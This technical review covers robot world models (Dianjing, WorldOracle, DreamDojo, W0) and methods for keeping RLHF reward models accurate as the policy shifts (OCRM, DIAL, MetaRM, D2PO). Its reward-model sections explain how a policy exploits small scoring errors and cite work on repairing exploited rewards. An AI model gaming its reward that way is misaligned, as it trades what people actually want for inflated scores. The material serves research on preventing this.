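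The 0.34% share is small only because H3 is so large. Dianjing trains about four times as many parameters as Suliga and colleagues train in their corrections, and it uses far more data than their 24 frames. But their world model could already predict how the robot pushes an ordinary box, whereas H3 had no input for robot commands.

Each command contains 52 numbers per step for AgiBot and 14 for YAM. Dianjing uses each robot's geometry to convert both into the same 30-number format. For each arm, seven numbers describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and eight give their absolute values (absolute orientation takes four numbers instead of three). The conversion uses the commands sent to the robot rather than the positions the arm later reached, because those positions would reveal part of the outcome. If a drawer jammed, for instance, the arm would stop short,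 and the model could detect the jam from its input.

The commands enter through a mechanism that H3 already has. Each block of the network shifts and scales its internal values by amounts that depend on the noise level. Dianjing adds a second term to these amounts:

$$\tilde m_{\ell,t} = m_\ell(\sigma) + W_\ell\, a_t,$$

where $m_\ell(\sigma)$ holds the original settings for block $\ell$, $a_t$ is the 30-number command for time $t$, and $W_\ell$ is a trainable matrix. As with LoRA, the added term starts at zero. Each command acts on the matching moment of the video. The other trainable parameters are rank-32 LoRA matrices in the attention layers.

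Dianjing also concentrates training on high noise levels. Earlier research found that video generators form motion and layout at high noise levels and fine appearance at low ones. H3 already generates good appearance, so Wang, Chen and colleagues shifted the training until more than half of the signal came from noise levels of 0.9 and above. Suppose a gripper closes near a piece of fruit. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the noisy input still shows whether the fruit is in the gripper, so the network can clean up the picture without using the commands. At $\sigma = 0.95$, the first frame and the commands are almost the only evidence of the outcome, so the network must use them to reduce its error. The change adds no parameters and needs no extra data.

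H3 generates 124 frames at a time. For longer videos, Dianjing passes the last three latent steps of each chunk and the first image to the next chunk through H3's existing input for reference images.

### What WorldOracle measures

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested Dianjing on WorldOracle, Duan and colleagues' benchmark of real robot recordings. Its robots pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers. A typical test episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail. The world model receives the first frame and the recorded commands, and generates the whole episode without any further real images. WorldOracle then compares the result with the real recording on three measures, each from 0 to 100:

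- *Physical state correctness.* At the end of each attempt, a vision-language model checks whether statements about the real outcome, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", are true of the generated frame.
- *Interaction spatial alignment.* This measures whether the arms and objects are in the right places throughout.
- *Key interaction area fidelity.* This compares appearance in the regions around the arms and objects, so an accurate background earns nothing.

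The main score is the average of the three measures. In pairwise comparisons, their rankings agreed with human judgement 88–93% of the time.

The table shows how Dianjing's score on 47 validation episodes rose as Wang, Chen and colleagues added its components one by one.

| Version | Physical correctness | Spatial alignment | Area fidelity | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 without adaptation | 38.41 | 19.56 | 15.50 | 24.49 |
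| Fine-tuned on robot video without commands | 47.89 | 38.16 | 29.90 | 38.65 |
| With commands | 60.84 | 58.87 | 38.35 | 52.69 |
| With training concentrated on high noise | 69.67 | 69.32 | 44.44 | 61.15 |
| With latent steps passed between chunks | 70.15 | 73.47 | 46.36 | 63.33 |

Robot video without commands added 14.2 points, about as much as the commands (14.0). More than a third of the total gain therefore came from learning what these robots and scenes look like and how they usually move. On recordings of a learned policy, the video added 7.6 points and the commands added 26.4. A policy pauses and corrects its movements, which probably makes them harder to predict from the scene alone.

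Concentrating training on high noise levels added 8.5 points. More elaborate ways of feeding in the commands lowered the score in shorter training runs on the same data. Drawing the gripper's path as a picture lowered it by 1.5 points, and using a separate encoder for the commands lowered it by 0.4. The drawing used a fixed canvas instead of the camera's view, so these runs did not test drawing the path exactly where it appears in the image.

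H3 started at 38.4 for physical correctness without receiving any commands, presumably because some statements about the outcome are easy to satisfy by luck. On full AgiBot episodes, Duan and colleagues report 38.3 for Ctrl-World, 38.0 for DreamDojo and 33.4 for Cosmos 3. The comparison is rough because the episodes and the automatic judge differed, but scores in the thirties on this measure are probably not evidence of much physical understanding.

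### Pretraining data and robot data in other systems

Ctrl-World and DreamDojo also began as general video generators. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Ctrl-World* by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on DROID, a public dataset recorded with Panda robot arms in 564 scenes. About 19,000 of DROID's 95,599 trajectories are failures, which they consider crucial for simulating a wide range of outcomes. The model generates video from three camera views and stays coherent for more than 20 seconds.

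V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues' latent-state robot model, also learned from DROID, but used less than 62 hours of it. Its frozen encoder had already trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Using less robot data doesn't necessarily mean it learns more efficiently than Ctrl-World, because predicting latent states is a different task from generating three camera views.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) adds a stage before training on robot data, in which a general video model is trained on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. The videos don't include commands, so a separate network compresses the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, which stand in for the action. To adapt the model to a robot, the team resets the first layer of the action input, feeds in the robot's real commands and fine-tunes every weight.

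| System | Starting point | Extra pretraining | Robot data for adaptation | What adaptation trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Video encoder, 1 billion parameters | None | Under 62 hours, Panda arm | A new predictor, 300 million parameters |
| Ctrl-World | Video generator, 1.5 billion | None | 95,599 trajectories, Panda arm | All weights |
| DreamDojo | Video generator, 2 or 14 billion | 44,711 hours of human video | A small dataset for each target robot | All weights |
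| Dianjing | Video generator, 33 billion | None | About 65 hours, AgiBot G2 and YAM | 114 million added parameters |

Adapting a model to a small dataset can still take a lot of training. By default, DreamDojo's adaptation runs for 50,000 steps on 128 GPUs, with 512 short clips per step. At 13 frames per clip and about 10 frames a second, that is roughly 9,000 hours of video, counting repeats.

### Why the reported hours are not a fair comparison

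On WorldOracle's official test, Dianjing scored highest on four of the five tracks. The short tracks cover the beginning of an episode, and the long tracks cover the whole episode. The policy track uses recordings of a learned policy. The last column gives the amount of training data Wang, Chen and colleagues list for each system.

| System | AgiBot, short | YAM, short | AgiBot, policy | AgiBot, long | YAM, long | Listed data |
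|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dianjing | 73.48 | 70.71 | 64.25 | 56.43 | 54.76 | 65 hours |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.20 | 62.97 | 62.61 | 62.57 | 49.34 | Over 1,000 hours |
| BWM | 66.08 | 62.91 | 57.26 | 54.53 | 54.73 | Over 2,000 videos |
| GigaWorld-1 | 56.69 | 57.50 | 38.96 | 45.45 | 46.40 | 12,980 hours |
| Cosmos 3 | 55.03 | 55.81 | 41.84 | 28.30 | 32.71 | 61,300 hours |
| DreamDojo | 52.22 | 51.08 | 42.36 | 29.15 | 28.52 | 44,700 hours |
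| Ctrl-World | 51.51 | 45.60 | 33.91 | 32.85 | 23.02 | 350 hours |

Only one of Dianjing's four first places is clear. Its 7.7-point lead on short YAM predictions is too large to be noise, but on long YAM episodes it leads BWM by just 0.03 points. Its leads on short AgiBot predictions and the policy track are smaller than the uncertainty in GE-Sim 2.0's scores, for which Duan and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about 1.3 and 2.4 points either way, respectively.

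GE-Sim 2.0 had a disadvantage on YAM, though. It draws the gripper's movement into the camera image, which requires knowing exactly where the camera is. WorldOracle provides no camera calibration for YAM, so Duan and colleagues had to estimate it. GE-Sim 2.0's generator had also trained on the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the G2. Dianjing needed only YAM's geometry, which is a practical advantage when adding another robot.

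Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that published scores reflect differences in backbone, data and training together. Duan and colleagues call the patterns in their results hypotheses, because the models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The last column therefore does not show that 65 hours of robot video can replace 44,700 hours of human video.

Dianjing's 65 hours include only its adaptation data and leave out all the video that went into H3, while the figures for DreamDojo and Ctrl-World describe training before adaptation. DreamDojo's 44,700 hours are human video used for pretraining. Ctrl-World's 350 hours come from the Panda arm, which is not one of WorldOracle's robots. That figure may be too low, since Gao and colleagues list DROID's 350 hours alongside 76,000 trajectories, which is about the number of successful ones. Duan and colleagues then adapted their robot baselines to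 AgiBot with the same 1,779 episodes that Dianjing used.

It is fairer to conclude that a frozen generator with 33 billion parameters, plus 65 hours of robot video, can match or beat smaller generators that also had other robot or human video. We can't tell from the results how much of this is due to H3's size, its pretraining data or Dianjing's training method. We also don't know whether fewer than 65 hours would be enough, because the comparisons between versions of Dianjing changed the method and kept the data fixed.

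### Where long predictions fail

In Duan and colleagues' tests, every model did worse on full episodes than on the first 30 seconds. On AgiBot, DreamDojo's score fell from 50.6 to 27.1, Cosmos 3's from 54.0 to 26.6 and GE-Sim 2.0's from 73.9 to 63.3. These models generate a long video in pieces, each starting from the end of the previous one, so an error such as a towel in the wrong place carries over into the next piece.

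GE-Sim 2.0 predicted the robot's arms more accurately than the objects they handled. Over full AgiBot episodes, it scored 97.0 for keeping the arms aligned in all three camera views but only 60.3 for physical correctness. The commands specify how the arms move throughout an episode, but not what happens to the objects. In one validation episode, GE-Sim 2.0 moved both arms as commanded but left a yellow towel on the table, although the real robot had hung it up. Dianjing correctly showed the robot hanging up this towel and a second one, but Wang, Chen and colleagues chose the episode as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Small objects were the hardest to predict, and GE-Sim 2.0 and other models did worst on the fruit-picking task.

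Passing latent steps between chunks raised Dianjing's scores on long episodes by 4.8 points on average. Other ways of connecting the chunks were worse. When the team fixed the first frame as an anchor, the model tended to copy it, and its score on long AgiBot episodes fell by 10.5 points. Passing ordinary pictures let position errors build up. Wang, Chen and colleagues think a real solution probably needs a memory that covers the whole episode.

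This matters less for a planner that looks a few steps ahead and then gets a new camera image than for someone testing a policy entirely inside the world model, because only the second relies on two-minute predictions.

### What more pretraining buys

DreamDojo provides a first estimate of the value of more human video. Gao and colleagues pretrained versions on different mixtures, adapted each to the same humanoid robot (the Fourier GR-1), and compared their predictions with real recordings. They used PSNR, which compares pictures pixel by pixel in decibels (dB). One extra decibel means about 21% less squared error. On scenes modelled on the largest part of the human video, the results were:

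| Human video in pretraining | PSNR |
|---|---|
| None | 18.27 dB |
| 55 hours recorded in the lab | 18.62 dB |
| Plus 829 hours from a public dataset | 18.71 dB |
| Plus 43,827 hours from crowdsourcing | 18.72 dB |

Most of the gain came from the first 55 hours, and almost none from the last 43,827. All versions trained for the same 50,000 steps, which may have been too few to benefit from the largest mixture. The final models trained for longer and reached 18.81 dB with 2 billion parameters and 18.92 dB with 14 billion. In 73.5% of comparisons, human judges preferred the physics of the 14-billion-parameter model to that of a model trained without human video. This suggests PSNR misses something, probably because it averages over the whole picture, which is mostly background.

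In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) scored predictions of hands and objects separately. They trained Cosmos 3 models on 300 to 30,000 hours of first-person video from about 14,000 people, then tested them on 150 clips from a separate recording campaign. The score is the area shared by the predicted and real outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. If a predicted cup and the real cup each cover 100 pixels and share 60 of them, the score is $60/140 = 0.43$. Tracking errors limit even a perfect prediction to about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

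Most of the additional video was unnecessary for placing hands accurately. Dong and colleagues added a coloured skeleton of the person's arms and hands to the input, drawn from the camera's viewpoint. With this input, a model trained on 300 hours of video placed the hands as accurately as the ordinary model trained on about 15,000. The ordinary model apparently needed much of its data to learn how body coordinates translate into positions in the picture, which a few lines of geometry can compute.

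Objects were a different matter. With the skeleton, the object score rose from about 0.436 at 300 hours to 0.492 at 3,000 and 0.527 at 30,000. The team fitted a curve of the form

$$S(D) = S_\infty - c\,D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of hours and $S_\infty$ the score that unlimited data would approach. They estimated $S_\infty$ at 0.565, compared with about 0.80 for hands. The distance to this limit was 0.129, then 0.073, then 0.038, so each tenfold increase in data removed nearly half of what was left. Continuing the pattern, 300,000 hours would reach about 0.545.

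Dong and colleagues reached 0.546 with 30,000 hours by adding extra noise during training to the parts of the picture where objects were moving, so that the network couldn't just copy an object's appearance from its noisy input. In a test at 10,000 hours, extra noise on moving objects raised the object score from 0.513 to 0.526, while the same treatment in random places gave 0.517. This supports Dianjing's emphasis on high noise, with a different generator and measure. Making the model four times larger raised the limit for objects by only 0.034.

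The fitted limits are uncertain. The models trained on fewer hours also received fewer training steps, so the curve mixes the effects of data and computation, and the predictions covered only 1.6 seconds. There is still a physical reason to expect a limit, because an object's response to a push depends on its mass, friction and stiffness, which a single picture rarely reveals. Even after training on thirty thousand hours of video of other boxes, a model would need data from a few pushes of a particular box to infer that it contains a hidden weight.

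The benefit for a new robot was similar. Dong and colleagues adapted three versions to a simulated humanoid and checked how often the generated video led to the same verdict, success or failure, as the simulator. Without the human video, the verdicts agreed 67% of the time. Adding the 30,000 hours of human video raised agreement to 71%, and adding the skeleton and extra noise raised it to 81%.

### How much robot data can pretraining save?

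In *Ropedia W0*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how much pretraining reduces the need for recordings of the target robot. They trained their model, W0, on about 10,000 hours of human video and 3,000 hours of robot video. In both, a projected skeleton shows the movement of the hands or grippers, and the camera's path is a separate input. They then adapted W0 and DreamDojo to the GR-1 humanoid with 1%, 10% or all of the available recordings. The table gives PSNR in dB on laboratory scenes.

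| Model | 1% of the data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.98 | 19.35 | 21.41 |
| W0, 5 billion | 20.85 | 21.02 | 21.74 |
| W0, 27 billion (14 billion active at a time) | 23.03 | 23.15 | 23.22 |

The larger W0 gained only 0.19 dB from the remaining 99% of the data, whereas DreamDojo gained 2.4 dB. Pretraining is not the only difference between them, because W0 receives skeletons and DreamDojo receives numerical commands. For a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues also adapted the same 5-billion-parameter network from the public weights of a video generator. With 1% of the data, W0's pretraining added 4.8 to 7.1 dB across three test sets. W0 adapted with 1% of the robot recordings even outperformed the public weights adapted with all of them.

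That is a much larger benefit than Dong and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. PSNR depends partly on how accurately a model predicts the background, the camera's movement and the position of the arms, all of which W0's inputs help to determine. It could therefore rise a lot while the predictions for objects improved only slightly. The target robot was also not always completely new, since W0's robot video could include the same type of robot from other datasets.

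On three other humanoid benchmarks, adapting the larger W0 with a few episodes per task achieved more than half (52% to 79%) of the PSNR gain from using all the data, though the remaining data still helped. AdaJEPA's much smaller models similarly benefited from both more pretraining data and adaptation.

The better predictions also improved decisions, at least in a small set of tasks. Liu and colleagues used W0 in a planner, with a separate value model to score its predictions. In simulation, the robot completed 92% of the task on average, compared with 85% for the best single policy and 53% for a random choice among the candidates. On a real humanoid, the corresponding figures were 55%, 45% and 26%.

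### WorldAgen and the amount of exploration

*WorldAgen* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation how long a robot should explore a new environment to adapt its pretrained model. It used a much smaller network, with 370 million parameters and a design taken from the Qwen3 language models. The network predicts both the robot's next actions and the next camera images. The robot first makes random movements while its camera records. LoRA then adapts the shared part of the network to predict the recorded images better, while the part that outputs actions stays frozen. This takes about eight minutes per task on one consumer graphics card.

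The team varied the amount of data on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm receives five instructions in a row. The score is the average number of instructions the arm completes before failing. The amount of data is the number of samples multiplied by the number of times the robot repeated the sampling.

| Adaptation data | Instructions completed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.87 |
| 6 | 3.871 |
| 90 | 3.922 |
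| 204 | 3.928 |
| 340 | 3.917 |

Six samples had no visible effect, and 90 brought most of the gain. Wan and colleagues interpret the dip at 340 samples as mild overfitting, in which the network gets better at generating images but worse at choosing actions. The evidence for that is thin, because changing only the LoRA rank moved the score between 3.918 and 3.930, about as much as the difference between 204 and 340 samples.

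The total gain on CALVIN is also small, about 0.06 more instructions completed out of five. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, adaptation raised the average success rate on ten tasks from 75.5% to 79.0%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. The success rate for putting a mug in a microwave rose from 35% to 60%, while the rate for placing a mug on a plate with a pudding beside it fell from 60% to 50%.

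## Keeping a reward model accurate as the policy changes

A world model can learn directly from each new recording, but a reward model needs people to judge each new kind of answer that the policy writes. Researchers have therefore tried to get more out of old comparisons and to find out how few new ones a reward model needs.

### How training moves the policy

Before reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a language model that engineers have trained to imitate example answers. This starting model, $\pi_1$, also writes the pairs of answers that people compare. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise the average of

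$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for making an answer more likely than the starting model did, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Engineers call it the KL penalty, because its average is proportional to a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model was accurate.

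Small scoring errors can still have large effects. The policy that maximises this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers contains a needless apology, and the reward model scores these answers 0.2 higher than the others. With $\beta = 0.05$, each becomes $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely relative to the others, and apologetic answers grow from 0.1% to about 5% of the total. If the gap is 0.5, they reach 96%. Apologies were so rare in the original comparisons that this error hardly affected the reward model's training loss.

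In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on small text-writing tasks whose true reward a program could compute. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, left it unchanged, and checked how often it correctly ranked pairs of outputs from the current policy. On most tasks, its accuracy fell as the policy trained, at some points to around 50%, which is no better than guessing.

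### Why unlimited old comparisons are not enough

More comparisons of the starting model's answers would reduce random error, but they would not change which answers the data mostly cover. Suppose a reward model can only learn whether longer summaries are better or worse. People like summaries more as they approach 100 words and less beyond that. The starting model mostly writes 40 to 80 words and only occasionally more than 100, so the best fit to the comparisons is "longer is better". Training against this score pushes the policy to 150 words, where longer summaries are worse. A dataset a thousand times larger would have the same proportion of long summaries, so the best fit would stay the same.

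This is a simple case of Ackermann and colleagues' result. The reward-model parameters $\theta^\circ$ best fit the starting policy's answers, and $\theta^*$ best fit the current policy's answers. Even unlimited old data only brings training closer to $\theta^\circ$.

The argument assumes that the reward model can't reproduce human judgement exactly. If it could, and the starting policy gave every answer some chance of appearing, the same parameters would be best for every policy, and training on unlimited old data would find them. Real reward models are far more flexible than a rule about length, but they are far simpler than people, and their training data is limited.

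### OCRM: reweighting the old comparisons

In the example, the few long summaries in the old data contain the right lesson, but the short ones outvote them. Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes. It needs no new labels. With $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the loss over $N$ comparisons is

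$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \log\sigma\big(r(x_j,y_{w,j}) - r(x_j,y_{l,j})\big), \qquad w_j = \frac{\pi(y_{w,j}\mid x_j)\,\pi(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}{\pi_1(y_{w,j}\mid x_j)\,\pi_1(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each of the two answers, the comparison gets a weight of 9. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss gives $\theta^*$ instead of $\theta^\circ$.

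The weakness is that a few comparisons can dominate. The formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as a weighted set. Four comparisons with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9 are about as informative as $12^2/84 \approx 1.7$ equally weighted ones. The problem is much worse for text, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or parts of words). The answers in Ackermann and colleagues' chatbot test were 106 tokens long. If the policy made each token 5% more likely, an answer's probability would grow by a factor of $1.05^{106} \approx 176$, and a pair of such answers would have a weight of about $176^2 \approx 31{,}000$.

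To avoid this, Ackermann and colleagues raise every weight to the power 0.001. That turns 9 into about 1.002 and 31,000 into about 1.010, so all the comparisons count again, but pairs that have become more likely get almost no correction. Pairs that have become extremely unlikely still lose some influence. For example, a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{100}$ gets a weight of about 0.9.

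OCRM works in stages. The policy trains on 100,000 of its own answers, then the reward model retrains with new weights, and the policy resumes training from where it stopped. In each later stage, the KL penalty measures the distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the starting model. In the tests, a reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs per dataset in place of people. It always chose the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained none of the disagreement found among human annotators.

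The table shows how often the same judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Task and policy | Starting model | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
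| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM gained 9 to 28 points over ordinary RLHF on summaries but only about 3 on the chatbot task. Only the first row averages several runs. OCRM also did better on summaries when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, scoring 70.4% compared with 57.0% for ordinary RLHF.

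The evidence that reweighting caused these gains is weaker. In a single run with the smallest model, ordinary RLHF reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. So most of the improvement came from letting the policy move further in steps, and the new reward models added between 1 and 4 points. Success also showed no clear trend as the weights got stronger, varying between 70.0% and 74.4% for exponents between 0.001 and 0.03.

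OCRM at least adds little training time. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight graphics cards, compared with 549 for ordinary training. But it needs the starting policy's probability for every answer in the dataset, and a developer who bought comparisons of other models' answers may not have those probabilities.

### DIAL and MetaRM: using new answers without labels

The current policy can produce any number of unlabelled answers at little cost. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use these to make old and new answers look alike inside the reward model, so that what it learned about the old answers carries over. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic. The critic learns to give old answers high values and new answers low ones, and the gap between the two averages estimates the distance $W$ between the two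 sets of internal representations. Training then changes the shared network to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda W,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on the old comparisons and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the alignment. The critic keeps searching for differences while the network removes them.

Most of Wu and Choudhury's results concern shifts other than changes in the policy. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when they adapted a reward model from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. With ten labelled comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples from a safety dataset, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.

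Wu and Choudhury tested policy-induced shift in one small experiment. They trained a policy with about 2 billion parameters on 227 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The policy had to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the rest. After each pass through the prompts, the policy wrote one new answer to each, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these answers. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. They show these results only as curves, without giving the size of the gain.

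Alignment can also match the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a reward model that has to pick the odd item out of a list. If it trains on lists of fruit with one vegetable and is then used on lists of vegetables with one fruit, it could align the two sets perfectly while learning only "not fruit". A shift caused by the policy could lead to a similar failure. If half of the old answers were good but the policy has since found a trick that makes 90% of its answers bad, forcing the old and new answers to look alike would make some bad answers resemble good ones.

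An earlier method, by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, starts from a different symptom. As the policy trained, the scores of two answers to the same prompt moved closer together. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model can no longer tell the answers apart, although the answers may also have become more alike. They define the spread of scores over $k$ new answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a prompt as

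$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)|\big).$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute $J$ on a batch of new answers.
2. Move a temporary copy of the reward model in the direction that increases $J$.
3. Compute the usual loss on old comparisons with the temporary copy.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original reward model.

According to Dou and colleagues' analysis, this gives more influence to old comparisons that also help to separate the new answers. But $J$ uses the absolute value of each gap, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same $J$ as scores of 1 and 3, and only the old comparisons determine which new answer should win. Dou and colleagues showed that the new reward models spread the scores more widely and stayed accurate on old comparisons, but they did not measure accuracy on new ones.

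The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and reused 161,000 dialogue comparisons and a separate set for summaries. Training alternated between retraining the reward model and training the policy. People then compared the policy's responses with the starting model's on 100 prompts per task. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
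|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 20 | 44 to 17 | 54 to 30 |
| 2 | 63 to 9 | 65 to 8 | 57 to 31 |
| 3 | 72 to 6 | 69 to 2 | 63 to 22 |
| 4 | 68 to 5 | 65 to 12 | 77 to 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 to 19 |

The early gains are large, and people also preferred the best MetaRM policy to ordinary RLHF on all three tasks, including by 67 to 5 on helpfulness. However, no baseline was trained for the same number of rounds with an ordinary reward model, and OCRM's results suggest that continuing training in stages can help a lot by itself. The declines after round 3 or 4 are within the noise for 100 prompts, although GPT-4's verdicts also became less favorable at the same points. The reward model's score was still rising in round 4 of the dialogue task, so it did not indicate that training should stop.

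More recent methods update the reward model much more often. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy writes a group of answers at every training step, and the reward model improves itself on them before it scores them. The same paper describes R2M, which feeds the policy's internal values into the reward model so that the scores can adjust as the policy changes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to a model that scores written critiques. It updates this model before each policy update, because a model trained only on early critiques may misjudge later ones. (It also calls its model MetaRM, but the method is a different one.)

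A developer can also prepare for a shift before it happens. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train the reward model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. They do this by giving extra weight to the comparisons with the highest loss in each batch. This improved average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, especially for reasoning. However, the method targets new kinds of prompts, and a policy may move further than the chosen distance during training.

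These methods use no new labels, so they cannot reveal that people dislike something absent from the old comparisons. For example, if the starting model never apologised, reweighting or aligning its answers will not show what people think of apologies.

### D2PO: a few new labels and a judge for the rest

Singhal and colleagues' method, D2PO, spends a small labelling budget during training instead of all of it beforehand. It relies on the assumption that a model learns to judge answers from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write good ones. The reward model acts as a judge:

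1. The judge and the policy both train on 1,600 initial comparisons.
2. The policy writes pairs of new answers, the judge picks the winners, and the policy trains on these verdicts with DPO.
3. At regular intervals, an annotator labels a small selection of the recent pairs, and the judge and the policy both train on these labels.
4. The process continues from step 2 with the updated judge.

Across four simple tasks, such as using as many different nouns as possible, the budget was 1,000 to 4,000 new labels beyond the first 1,600. The judge labelled another 16,000 to 64,000 pairs. The "human" labels came from programs or other models.

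Collecting all the labels on the starting model's answers worked much worse than collecting the same number throughout training. The judge in D2PO stayed well above chance and sometimes improved with at most 5,600 labels in total, while the fixed reward model became unreliable despite having 50,000. A few thousand recent labels were therefore more useful than ten times as many old ones, at least for small models with noise-free labels.

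The benefit of letting the judge label the rest is less consistent. On one task, D2PO with 100 new labels matched a policy trained only on annotators' labels with 300. On arithmetic, it did not clearly reduce the number of labels needed. In a more realistic chat test, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and 500 new GPT-4 labels that cost $60, D2PO reached higher rewards than the alternatives, but results on AlpacaEval, a separate chat benchmark, showed no consistent pattern.

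Keeping the judge separate from the policy also made training more stable. When the policy judged its own answers, training failed on two of the four tasks but gave the best result on another. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the policy's noisy verdicts make its later judgements less reliable.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), from Google DeepMind, updates the reward model after each batch of preference labels and then updates the policy using the new scores. With Gemma models, this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. Part of the reduction comes from choosing informative pairs to label. Versions that updated the policy without a reward model were not competitive, which supports Singhal and colleagues' case for a separate reward model.

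Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. In the paper, an "affirmative nudge", a small positive amount added to the signal that trains the policy, prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. However, the choices came from a simulator, so the tenfold saving was shown only for simulated people. The paper's projection of a thousandfold saving extrapolates far beyond its data.

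### Fresh comparisons in every round

The simplest and most expensive option is to keep collecting new human comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loop in which the current policy generates new answers, annotators compare them, and both the reward model and the policy train on the enlarged dataset. The old comparisons are still valid, so they can stay in the dataset.

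Annotators can't label every pair of recordings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares its method for repairing rewards that a policy has exploited with a baseline that collects new labels in rounds. Each round of the baseline draws up to 200 recordings from the current policy, which form up to 19,900 pairs, and people label only the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

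Meta collected new comparisons in repeated rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, according to Dou and colleagues, who object that doing this continually takes a lot of time and money. Buying a new batch for each of four rounds would take nearly six months and, at the price Lambert gives for a smaller contract, cost $2 million.

Current practice is harder to quantify. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes training a reward model on "a large volume" of comparisons of text and images but gives no count. It describes the reward model's accuracy as critical to the whole procedure. For mathematics, Apple checked answers with rules instead of a reward model. These rules don't become outdated when the policy changes, so a developer can reserve its human labels for questions without a checkable answer.

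### Would comparing two answers directly help?

A direct preference model takes two answers and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first, instead of scoring one answer at a time. Munos, Valko and colleagues argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a model depends much less than a reward model on the policy that wrote the training answers.

The argument considers what each model would learn from unlimited data. A preference model would learn what share of people prefer one answer to another, which is fixed for any two answers, whichever policy wrote them. A score summarises how an answer compares with all the others in the data, so it can change when those others change.

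An example from their paper, slightly simplified, shows the difference. Two-thirds of people prefer answer B to answer A, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer C to B. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle. Suppose the old policy's data contain only comparisons of A with B and of A with C. A Bradley-Terry model then scores B above A by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and A above C by the same amount. The gap between B and C is 1.39, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer B to C, but only a third do. If the data had contained only comparisons of B with C and of A with C, the model would have scored A highest and B lowest.

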